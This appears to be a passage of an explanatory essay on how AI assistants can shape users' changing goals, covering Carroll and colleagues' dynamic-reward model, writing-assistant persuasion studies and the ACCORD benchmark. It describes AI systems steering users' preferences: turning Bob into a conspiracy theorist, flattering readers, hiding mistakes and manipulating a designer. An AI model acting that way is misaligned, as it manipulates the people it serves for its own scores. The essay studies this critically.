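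List (2003) gave each of a group of sports memorabilia traders one of two similarly valuable items at random and offered to swap it for the other. If the traders had settled preferences, about half of them should have wanted to swap. Inexperienced traders swapped much less often, so their preference depended on what they happened to receive. Experienced dealers swapped nearly half the time.

But practice can make people consistent without revealing a preference they already had. Someone who loses money through a reversal might learn to match her prices to her earlier choices. The buyers of wine and keyboards were also consistent, even though their prices depended on an arbitrary number.

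Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) tested another possibility, that people adjust their valuations towards the market price. They had people bid for lotteries in repeated auctions and found some tendency for bids to move towards earlier prices. The amount others will pay for a lottery is weak evidence of how much someone would enjoy owning it, so these auctions seem to have shaped valuations as well as revealed them.

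Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) report in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that most researchers take the middle position that people construct preferences while something is new to them. That seems right for many purchases, but it leaves open whether a different first experience would have led to a different stable preference.

### Giving people different first options

A better test would vary the starting point at random and then give people time to get away from it. For the bakery logo, it could work like this:

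1. Recruit 200 designers who have no clear preference between a hand-drawn loaf and a single letter. A small improvement to either logo should not settle their choice.
2. Pick half of them at random to develop a loaf first, and have the others start with a letter.
3. Give them all the same tools and plenty of time, and make sure that each of them works seriously on both kinds of logo.
4. At the end, have them choose between finished logos that somebody else drew, so that pride in their own work doesn't decide the matter. Ask again a few weeks later.

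The share of designers who prefer a loaf should end up about the same in both groups if they are finding goals they already had, but should differ if their goals depend on the route they took. Suppose 60% of those who started with a loaf end up preferring one, compared with 40% of those who started with a letter. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 14 points. A true gap of 20 points would mean the starting point decided the final preference of at least one designer in five.

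A gap could also mean that people stopped exploring too soon, so the experiment should include groups with different amounts of time. If the gap is 40 points after an hour and close to zero after a month, most designers were finding their preferences slowly. If it stays at 40 points however long they work, they probably made their preferences, though no experiment can rule out that even more time would have closed the gap.

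Matching shares are not conclusive either. Starting with a loaf might attract some designers to loaves and put others off, and the two effects could cancel out. Or designers might all form the same new goal under a shared influence, such as a fashion for plain lettering. This second possibility matters less to an assistant than to a philosopher, because if designers reach the same goal from nearly any starting point, the assistant can make a correct or incorrect prediction about it whether or not the goal already existed.

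Several studies have part of this design. The noise experiment randomised the starting price and gave people repeated trials, but it measured valuations of a sound, and the trials took less than half an hour. David Jansson and Steven Smith (1991) showed some designers an example solution before they started and gave others only the brief. Those who saw the example used more of its features, including some the instructions had ruled out. This shows a first option can influence a design, but the sessions were short and the researchers measured what people drew rather than what they wanted.

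Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) ran a similar test on whole crowds. More than 14,000 people visited a website with 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors were assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" and could see how often earlier visitors in their world had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different worlds, though the songs that people liked best without seeing download counts rarely did badly. This suggests that quality limited how well a song could do but didn't determine its success. The experiment tracked what crowds downloaded, but not how individuals' tastes developed.

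Hoeffler, Ariely and Patricia West (2006) looked more closely at how individual tastes develop. They argued that a good early experience can narrow what people try later, so their eventual preferences depend on where they started. If so, a designer who enjoys her first loaf may never give the letter a fair chance unless somebody makes her. None of these studies combines randomly assigned first options with long creative work and a measure of the maker's final goal.

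### Why the answer may depend on the kind of goal

Goals are more likely to converge when people can try the same few options repeatedly and get clear feedback. Someone choosing an office chair can sit in five chairs for a week each, and the bad ones will hurt her back whichever she tries first. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve also had something stable to return to, because their problems mostly stayed the same even as their criteria changed.

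A designer can explore only a small fraction of the possible designs. If developing a logo involves 20 successive choices between two directions, it has more than a million possible routes, and she might follow a few dozen. Each choice also affects which comparisons she makes next. After a week of drawing loaves, she may be comparing crusts, while a designer who started with letters may be comparing serifs. Even if there were a logo she would like best, she probably wouldn't find it, and if she did, her standards might have changed by then.

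One goal can contain both kinds of preference. On the architecture walk, the user's feet would probably have started to hurt at about the same hour whatever she had gone to see, so an assistant's estimate of how much walking she would enjoy could have been wrong. But her interest in old buildings may have depended on the first draft. The assistant could therefore estimate her stamina while treating her choice of theme as still open.

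The assistant could also run a small version of the random test with a single user. After the designer has spent a day on the loaf logo, the assistant could offer her an equally polished letter logo to work on, then a different loaf later in the week. If she keeps coming back to the loaf from different starting points, she probably has a settled preference for it, although she may also just remember her last choice. If she keeps preferring whichever logo she worked on last, the order in which the assistant shows her the options is influencing what she wants.

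## Whose version of the goal counts when the assistant influences it?

If the bakery's designer comes to prefer whichever logo she worked on last, an assistant can determine her preference by choosing what to show her. Suppose it drafts a logo based on a letter, and she drops the loaf design and is delighted with the result. The assistant did well by her current standard, but it steered her away from what she originally wanted. An assistant that optimises her goal needs a rule for choosing between these standards, and if nobody writes one, its training method will determine the rule by default.

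### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning, which has one fixed reward function. In their *dynamic-reward* version, the person's reward function can change at every step, and the assistant's actions can change it. The model consists of:

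- the possible states of the world, *s*;
- the person's possible states of mind, *θ*, which include anything that affects her judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- the actions open to the assistant, *a*;
- a rule that gives the probability of the next *s* and *θ*, given the present ones and the assistant's action;
- a reward function, *R*_θ, for each state of mind.

Each reward function can rate any step, including one the person takes in a different state of mind. For example, a designer who now loves the loaf may be appalled by a future in which she happily draws letters.

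A *policy* is a rule for what the assistant does in each situation. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is best according to all of them, the assistant can follow it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which reward functions count.

They count a policy as influencing the person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways her reward function could develop, compared with an assistant that does nothing. If her taste would have drifted towards plain lettering anyway, the assistant hasn't influenced her by drawing some. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is best under it influences the person. This includes influence that is only a side effect, so the assistant doesn't need to be trying to change her goals.

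In practice, it is hard to know what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. The designer might have worked alone, asked a colleague or opened a different assistant, and each could have shaped her taste differently. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest extra caution where the comparison is especially unclear.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an assistant can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The table gives his ratings of a single step.

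| Whose rating | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even at times when he would have come to believe them, while Bob the conspiracy theorist always wants to see them. No policy is best by both standards, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

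Suppose the assistant adds up the ratings that Bob gives at each moment. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 points, because Bob still hates it, but every later one earns 100. Over *n* steps the totals are

always showing them = −100 + 100 × (*n* − 1)

always doing nothing = 10 × *n*

After two steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories has earned 0 points and doing nothing has earned 20. After three, the totals are 100 and 30. An assistant that plans at least three steps ahead therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start.

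A critic could accept this result because Bob ends up more satisfied. Carroll and colleagues reply that the sum rests on two contested assumptions: that satisfaction adds up over time, and that a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. The critic might also think that natural Bob set his rating too high, since he is facing a lasting change. If he rated the first step at −1,000, showing him conspiracy theories for ten steps would total −100, compared with 100 for doing nothing. But the other Bob could respond by rating each of his nine steps at 1,000. Each version can keep exaggerating to outweigh the other, and the model sets no limit on this.

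Carroll and colleagues then give a different example with the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would side with energised Diana but reject the judgement of Bob the conspiracy theorist. A rule based only on the payoffs can't support both views, because the payoffs are identical. Any difference between the cases must come from something the model leaves out, such as how the change came about.

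### Holding the user to the initial goal

An assistant could prevent what happened to Bob by scoring everything against the goal he had at the start. It would then have no incentive to make him easier to please, but it might still change him.

Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that optimises his initial ambition ignores changes in his goals when it scores a policy. It therefore pushes him into poetry, which changes his goals, and keeps him there although he now rates every step at −10. Over 100 such steps he loses 1,000 points by his own current standard, and other versions of the example can make the loss arbitrarily large.

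The initial goal can also trap someone. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learned his goal, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then drifted back to his natural state, it would make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob about his goal again every month might not help, because if the assistant has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will give the same answer each time.

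Lock-in is a particular danger when the user has yet to discover his goal. The user who answered "five, maybe?" was only guessing how many museums he wanted, and an assistant that optimised for that initial answer would keep experience from correcting it.

### How far ahead the assistant plans

Limiting the assistant's foresight can reduce influence. In Bob's case, an assistant that plans only two steps ahead does nothing, because it has no time to recover the initial loss. Some forms of influence also take many steps, so a short plan can't include them. Carroll and colleagues proved a partial converse for simple cases where nothing is random and the change can't be undone. If the person's average rating after the change would be higher than the best average without it, then adding up moment-by-moment ratings favours influence once the plan is long enough.

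But a short plan can also leave out later harm. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces trust over time, so a recommender that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead will account for the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. In an example they constructed, influence is the best choice for plans of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones. No length is safe in general, and lengthening the plan to discourage clickbait might make it worthwhile for the recommender to get users addicted.

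### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which version of the person should judge each step. They found that each either leads to undesirable influence in some case or is too cautious to be much use.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Reason for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Rates each step by the person's standard at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist |
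| Final reward | Rates every step by the person's last standard | People often judge better in hindsight | Permits any influence that leaves the person pleased |
| Initial reward | Rates every step by the person's first standard | Changing the person's mind can't change the standard | Locks goals in, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Rates each step by the standards she would probably have had then without the assistant | People's goals develop anyway | Rules out improving on that development, and still makes Derek a poet |
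| Constrained real-time reward | Uses real-time ratings, but allows only policies that leave her goals to develop as they would have anyway | Prevents influence entirely | Often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Considers only the current step, by the current standard | The assistant can't plan to change later ratings | Chooses clickbait, and does worse at tasks that need planning |
| Privileged reward | Rates every step by one chosen standard | One version of the person may be the right judge | Somebody has to choose the version, and optimising it can still change her |
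| ParetoUD | Requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction by every standard, then rejects it if another such policy is better by one standard and no worse by any | No version of the person loses | May leave only inaction |

Some existing methods resemble these objectives under simplifying assumptions. A recommender system that learns from clicks roughly optimises real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. The usual training for chat assistants is closer to final reward, since people compare responses after reading them. An assistant can do well in that comparison by flattering the reader or hiding a mistake. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant that learned to maximise her eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health and support her unhealthy habits, leaving her truly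 satisfied.

### One designer, four objectives

An invented example shows how four of these objectives treat the same piece of work. The designer has four days and starts with a brief for a friendly loaf. Each day, the assistant can help with the loaf, draft a letter, or leave her to draw the loaf alone. If it drafts a letter, she is so taken with it that, from the next day on, her brief is for a logo that stays clear at small sizes. Her ratings for one day's work are:

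| Whose rating | Loaf, no help | Help with the loaf | Help with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer with her first brief | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Designer after the letter draft | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The objectives then score two four-day plans as follows:

| Objective | Loaf for four days | Letter for four days | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 24 | 8 | Loaf |
| Real-time | 24 | 2 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 29 | Letter |
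| Final | 24 | 36 | Letter |
| ParetoUD | Better than no help by both briefs | Worse than no help by the first brief | Not four days of the letter |

Under the initial objective, the assistant never shows her the letter, so she never learns that she might prefer it. Under the real-time objective, the assistant shows it to her immediately, because three good days make up for one bad one. With only two days, it would choose the loaf, which would score 12 points to the letter's 11. Under the final objective, the assistant would choose the letter even with one day, because that objective doesn't count how she felt while the assistant was changing her mind.

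ParetoUD allows the assistant to change the user's brief, as long as it also does enough of what she first asked for. Four days without help are worth 16 points by the first brief and 8 by the later one. If the assistant spends one day on the letter and three on the loaf, the plan scores 20 and 18. With two days on each, it scores 16 and 24, which still leaves neither version of her worse off. Three days on the letter would score only 12 by the first brief, so the rule forbids it. The rule permits spending no days, one day or two on the letter, but it doesn't determine which of these to choose.

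Someone could fill that gap by dividing the benefits between her earlier and later selves. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a 2024 framework by Klassen and others for judging how satisfied several parties are over a whole course of events, not after each output. If the designer's two selves were the parties, giving each two days might look fair. But equal shares would still require a decision about fairness, particularly since one of those selves exists only because the assistant drafted a letter.

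All four objectives have further trouble when the designer starts without a settled brief. In the model, she has a complete reward function at every moment, whereas a person with an unformed goal has incomplete preferences. The initial objective would then give no basis for choosing between the loaf and the letter. ParetoUD would get stricter, because it applies every standard she could come to hold, and an open goal could develop in many directions. It rules out any policy that is worse than inaction by any one of these standards, so it may allow the assistant to do less for her than for a designer with a settled brief.

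### Adding her state of mind to the model

A reinforcement learning researcher might suspect that the problem comes from separating the person from the world. The designer's state of mind is a fact like any other, so the model could include it in the description of the situation, and one reward function could then cover every case:

*r* = *R*(*s*, *θ*, *a*, *s*′, *θ*′)

Here *s* and *θ* describe the world and her state of mind before a step, and *s*′ and *θ*′ describe them afterwards.

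On the day the assistant drafts the letter, the designer starts with one brief and finishes with another. She would rate the day's work 2 before the change and 9 after it. The larger description records both briefs, but whoever writes *R* still has to choose the 2, the 9 or some mixture. Researchers usually apply the standard she holds at the start of each step, which is the real-time objective. In doing so, they pick a version of the person without discussing the choice.

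Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that once somebody has chosen any of these objectives, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent it. The state includes the full history, and the assistant gets all its reward at the end. Because the ordinary model can express every answer to whose version of the goal counts, adopting it doesn't settle the question.

### What assistance changes

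The examples so far are invented, and Carroll and colleagues leave tests with real people to later work. Most experiments on assistance measure what people make, because that is easier to record than what they want.

Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs*, had 353 people design chairs on a screen, using controls for features such as colour, material and leg type. Each person worked through three phases of about five minutes:

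1. They designed chairs that they liked.
2. They designed chairs that were cheerful, dependable or unique, depending on which goal the researchers had given them.
3. They continued with the same goal, but now saw a score from 0 to 100 after every change.

For 178 participants, the score measured how closely a chair resembled those that an earlier group of 120 people had made for the same goal. For the other 175, it rewarded an arbitrary combination of features that was unrelated to the goal and differed from person to person. The researchers told everyone they could use the score however they liked.

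Once people could see a score, they made more changes, made them faster, and kept adjusting the same feature for longer. Average scores rose by 19.1 points in the group shown the relevant score and by 9.6 in the group shown the arbitrary one. The researchers rescored the second group's chairs for relevance to the goal and found that these had improved too, so the arbitrary score had not led people away from the task. Each person's chairs became more alike in the last phase, though variety fell much less than it would have if everyone had converged on the top-scoring chair.

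Nath and colleagues conclude that the scores "did not seem to shape design intent" and that people used them to pursue goals they already had, but the experiment was not a strong test of this. The researchers supplied the goal, so nobody had to form one. They also didn't repeat the first phase at the end, which could have shown whether the score had changed which chairs people liked. Everyone saw the score in the last phase, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

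Designing a unique chair comes closest to an open goal, because a chair can be unusual in many ways. The relevant score helped least with this goal. Participants found it no more useful than the arbitrary score, probably because it rewarded resemblance to other people's chairs. Those designing a cheerful or dependable chair could tell the two scores apart. People need some idea of what they want before they can recognise that a score is irrelevant to it, and they have less of an idea while their goal is still forming.

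Image generators seem to narrow people's ideas. In a 2024 study, Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues had 60 people sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar after seeing an example. Those who used an image generator stayed closer to the example than those who worked without help, and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. This extends Jansson and Smith's finding about example solutions to a tool that people often use to get past their first idea. Both studies measured what people drew, but not what they wanted.

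Studies of writing provide better evidence that assistance can change people's views. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions shifted the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. In two later experiments with more than 2,500 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on other social issues. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them about the bias did not reduce its effect.

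Opinions about social media differ from design goals, and people may have stronger views about their own work than about a topic they are given in a study. The opinions they report in a survey straight after writing may also fade. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which is about unstable moral judgements as feedback for AI systems, points out that data collected from people over time can show whether and how their preferences change. The designer's assistant needs the same kind of evidence before it treats one enthusiastic reaction to a letter as a new brief.

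A goal that is still forming is probably easier to influence than a settled one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research on how choices affect later preferences. After choosing between options, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens most when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If the designer picks the letter just because the assistant listed it first, choosing it may itself give her a reason to prefer letters.

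### Teachers and editors

People influence each other's goals all the time, often for good reasons. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to develop values such as fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns try to change how people feel about smoking. In their view, influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so designers should govern it rather than try to eliminate it.

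They criticise ParetoUD for this reason. Inaction always passes the test of being at least as good as inaction, so they expect the rule to favour it in many real cases. It does so for Bob and Diana, because no other policy passes. But the second half of the rule rules out inaction whenever another policy is better by some standard and worse by none, as help with the loaf was for the designer. The rule is too cautious when versions of a person disagree sharply, but it can be useful when they agree on a lot.

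Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI system should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change her. Her preferences should stay coherent, she should endorse the changes on reflection, her beliefs should stay grounded in evidence, the system should not manipulate her, and she should keep her ability to act when the future is uncertain. They write the limit on reflective endorsement as

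*D*(*τ*; *θ*_T) ≤ *ε*

where *τ* is the whole course of events, *θ*_T is her state of mind at the end, *D* measures how dissatisfied she then is with what happened, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction that the designers of the system will allow.

This limit has the same weakness as final reward, because the person who judges the influence has already been changed by it. Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse what the assistant did. The requirement for well-grounded beliefs could still rule it out, since the assistant had to make him believe falsehoods. That requirement helps less with the designer, who can prefer a letter to a loaf without believing anything false.

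Coherence helps in cases like a second story about Alice. She tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order some. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants from longer-term commitments and values, so the assistant could treat the new request as a craving that conflicts with a commitment. But Alice may have thought about it and decided that her rule was too strict. The assistant can ask her which it is, though her answer might be less reliable if she is hungry.

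Another approach is to ask the person in advance which kinds of influence she would accept. Carroll and colleagues note that their reward functions rate what happens but can't directly rate a change from one reward function to another, and suggest allowing this. Such a rating is a *meta-preference*, a preference about how one's own preferences should change. The designer could have one before she has any view about loaves and letters. She might want to see unfamiliar drafts and hear blunt criticism, but not want the assistant to flatter her or hide a promising alternative.

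Meta-preferences can also justify influence that ParetoUD would forbid. Callard's music student may find an hour of difficult listening worse than no class, judged by her present taste. If ParetoUD compared only those ratings, it would rule out the class, even though she enrolled because she wanted her taste to change. Diana is in a similar position if she signed up for the personal trainer knowing she would resent the nudges. If somebody installed it on her phone without asking, the payoffs would be the same but the influence would be much harder to defend.

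These proposals, and the way good editors work, suggest some signs that the assistant's influence on the designer was legitimate:

- She agreed beforehand to this sort of influence, even if she couldn't predict the result.
- The assistant gave its real reasons for suggesting the letter, and its suggestion would still have worked if she had known how it chose what to show her.
- She could easily have refused, and the loaf was still there if she wanted to go back to it.
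- She still prefers the letter after a few days away from the assistant and another serious look at the loaf.

None of these signs is decisive. People agree to things they don't understand, and a designer who has spent three weeks on a letter may defend it out of pride. A good teacher sometimes changes a student in ways the student would have refused beforehand. Still, the signs can separate cases that Carroll and colleagues' payoffs can't. If the assistant drew the letter because the baker had mentioned tiny stickers, and told the designer so, it influenced her much as a colleague might. If it drew the letter because letters are easier for it to draw, and called the loaf dated to get her to agree, it manipulated her, even if she ends up equally happy.

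The comparison with teachers and editors is also limited because an editor usually has no stake in how long a novelist keeps talking to her, while a company may earn more from an assistant that holds people's attention. Carroll and colleagues warn that such pressures will often conflict with users' interests, and say their own results show how hard the problem is even without those pressures.

An assistant also reaches far more people than an editor does. Designers who work with an editor may pick up her preference for plain lettering, but other editors will have other tastes. If 10,000 designers use the same assistant, any bias it has toward plain lettering affects all of them. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the results less diverse as a group. Each person might reasonably have accepted every suggestion, so asking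 them individually whether they endorse the influence would not reveal the loss of diversity.

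## How can success be measured when the goal changes?

The usual way to test an assistant is to fix a target beforehand and measure how close the result comes to it. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft players had a finished house to copy, and CollabLLM's simulated writers worked towards articles that already existed. A fixed target makes assistants easy to compare because they all face the same test, but using one assumes that the user wants the same thing from start to finish. If the bakery's designer asks for a loaf and ends up wanting a letter, the letter counts as a failure when the target is the loaf, and an assistant loses marks for drawing the loaf she asked for when the target is the letter. If she had no preference at the start, whoever designs the test has to invent one for her.

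A fixed target can mislead even when the goal stays the same. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as changing a flight. τ-bench gives an AI agent a reward of 1 if the company's database ends up in exactly the expected state, and 0 otherwise. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these judgements were probably wrong, since customers can't see the database. Later audits also found faults in the tasks. But a customer may be happy with several outcomes, and only one earns the reward.

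### The first request, the last day and three months later

An evaluator could replace the fixed target with a measure of how well the result fits the user's first request, how satisfied the user is at the end, or how the user judges the result some time later. The choice of standard can change which assistant scores higher.

Suppose two similar designers each ask for a friendly loaf. One gets an assistant that refines the loaf. The other gets an assistant that also shows her a bold letter, and she likes it so much that she drops the loaf. They rate their logos out of 10:

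| Standard | Assistant that refines the loaf | Assistant that suggests the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the first request | 9 | 3 |
| Satisfaction on the last day | 6 | 9 |
| Judgement after three months of use | 7 | 5 |

On the last day, the letter is new and looks striking on a screen. Three months later it is above the shop, and people keep mistaking the bakery for a bank. The loaf is a bit dull but shows that the shop is a bakery. The assistant that suggested the letter scores higher on satisfaction at the end, while the one that refined the loaf scores higher on the other two standards. If customers had loved the letter, the assistant that suggested it would have scored higher on the later judgement too.

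How well the result fits the first request is easy to measure, but this standard holds the user to early guesses, such as "five, maybe?" for the number of museums. Satisfaction at the end allows for what the user has learned, but it also rewards the assistant for making the user easier to please. A later judgement gives the excitement time to wear off and takes account of how the result works in use, but it also depends on luck. For example, a rival whose logo uses a similar letter might open next door. A designer who has lived with only one logo may have grown attached to it, and the assistant's influence may not have worn off. There is also no obvious date on which to ask her, and the delay makes this standard impractical for training a model on thousands of responses.

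For work that people have to live with, the later judgement still seems the best of the three measures. The first request is more useful as a record of where the user started than as a measure of success.

### A benchmark with four kinds of preference

*ACCORD* (2026) comes closer than most benchmarks to testing goals that change. It has 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios, in which an AI agent helps a simulated user. The shopping agent searches a simulated store with more than a million products. The travel agent makes two to four bookings, such as a flight and a hotel, with about 14 options for each. The user's preferences are of four kinds:

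- Hard underspecified: the user needs a certain shoe size but mentions it only if the agent asks.
- Soft underspecified: the user would like a product without genetically modified ingredients, but would be 40% satisfied with one that has them.
- Unachievable: the user wants strawberry, which isn't available, and accepts vanilla once the agent explains this.
- Triggered: the user has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes, and wants them once the agent mentions a shoe that has them.

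Each preference gets a score *r* between 0 and 1, and the outcome score is the average over all *n* preferences:

outcome score = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

If the agent buys the wrong type of product, the score is 0. In one scenario, the user wants a protein powder and has six preferences. Suppose the agent finds one that is dairy-free, gluten-free, vanilla and within budget, but it contains genetically modified ingredients and comes in the wrong size. The outcome score is then

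(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0) / 6 ≈ 0.73

The benchmark also reports how often an agent satisfies every preference in full, which this purchase does not.

The researchers tested five language models. The strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in 25.7% of shopping scenarios and 21% of travel scenarios. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score for each kind of preference, counting only the scenarios it completed. Newer models may do better.

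| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecified | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Soft underspecified | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

In shopping, no model scored above 0.30 on triggered preferences. An agent can't uncover them by asking general questions, because the user responds only when the agent mentions the right feature. In travel, several models, including Claude, did worse on unachievable preferences, although the paper calls triggered preferences the hardest kind in both domains. The higher travel scores for triggered preferences may be partly due to the researchers building the scenarios so that one option satisfies everything the user could want. An agent that finds this option by asking about other things satisfies the triggered preference by accident.

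The shopping figures for triggered preferences are also rather uncertain, because the 100 scenarios contain only about 35 such preferences. In separate checks, the simulated user revealed triggered preferences in only 78% of the shopping cases where it should have, and 75% of the travel cases, so the agents weren't responsible for every failure.

The researchers also tried making the agents declare, before every step, whether they were unsure about a relevant preference. An agent that was unsure had to speak to the user before doing anything else. This changed the GPT and Claude models' overall scores by less than 0.03, and at best, Claude still met every preference in only 29.1% of shopping scenarios. The weaker models asked so many questions that they often ran out of turns. Llama 3.1's completion rate in travel scenarios fell from 95.7% to 22.5%.

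### Answers that exist before the conversation

*ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as forming during the conversation, but the researchers write them into the simulated user's instructions beforehand. For each shopping scenario, they pick a target product at random and then create a person who might want it. As with *DiscoverLLM*'s intent trees, the right answer exists before the first message, so both tests can measure how well an assistant helps someone discover a goal but not how well it helps them form one.

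Suppose the agent mentions ready-made shakes to someone shopping for protein powder, and she realises she would never get round to mixing the powder. A real shopper might buy the shakes and be grateful. In *ACCORD*, that purchase would probably score 0, because a shake is not a protein powder.

A researcher could instead give the simulated user a rule for forming goals, such as becoming interested in whichever theme it sees developed first. The conversation would then have no fixed answer, but the results would depend on the rule. The researcher would need to know how real people form goals to choose a realistic rule, and even then would need a separate standard for judging the result.

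### Simulated and real users

Simulated users behave differently from people even when the goal is fixed. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that few studies had compared the two directly, and larger comparisons followed in 2026.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues used τ-bench to compare people with 31 language models playing the same customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most simulated users were more cooperative than people and gave more information at once. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 also rated the conversations more favourably than people did, by 18% of the scale overall. In a small test, the researchers instructed one model to behave more like the people they had studied. Some features improved, but its overall resemblance to people fell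 from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to act as users in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the US. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39% with people. Chance may explain part of the difference on the hardest tasks, because the researchers chose tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, and it would probably have succeeded at some of them in a sixth. But the choice of simulator also mattered, since using a different model as the simulated user raised the same agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

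The simulated users also represented some people better than others. Among US participants, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

In both studies, people followed written instructions about what to want, so the results show how well language models imitate people with assigned goals. The gap between the models and people could be larger when people work on their own projects.

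In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used 351 sessions in which real users worked with AI agents on projects such as web apps and games. For each session, a language model wrote a profile of the user from the conversation and the final files. A simulated user with that profile then repeated the project with another agent.

The researchers introduced ten faults into the simulated users, such as approving broken work, and tested whether existing evaluation methods detected them. Three earlier sets of measures each detected five or six, and their combined scores favoured the simulated users that approved broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had designed both the faults and the measures.

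One of the new measures checks whether the simulated user keeps the original goal, and counts replacing it as a failure. This is useful for catching a simulator that forgets its task. But if an early draft led the original user to an idea, the profile may contain that idea from the start. If a different draft then leads the simulated user to a different idea, the measure may count a realistic change of mind as an error.

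### Changing the criteria while grading

People also revise their standards when they are only grading someone else's work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied nine practitioners who used language models in their jobs (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). The researchers gave them a prompt for extracting names from 100 tweets and a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for each one. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen picked the checks that best matched their grades.

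Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria. The researchers called the resulting changes *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants started with a rule that every extracted item must be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked that it was "hard to know until you see it". One participant gave some outputs bad grades just to be consistent with earlier grades, so consistent grades don't always mean that someone's criteria are settled.

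The study was small and used a task that the researchers supplied, but it shows that a person's standard can change within one session. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to suit what the model could do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes and asked how far they were genuine and how far they were reactions to the particular outputs people saw. Showing people different outputs at random would help separate the two.

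Later tools have tried to work with criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which develops scoring criteria from the outputs. The paper also notes that many tools still have users supply the criteria first.

An automatic judge may not change its verdicts when a person revises a criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations and reversed the criterion for judging each response. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, though the researchers checked a selection by hand. If judges are this insensitive, a designer could rewrite her criteria and get much the same scores.

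### Rubrics as rewards

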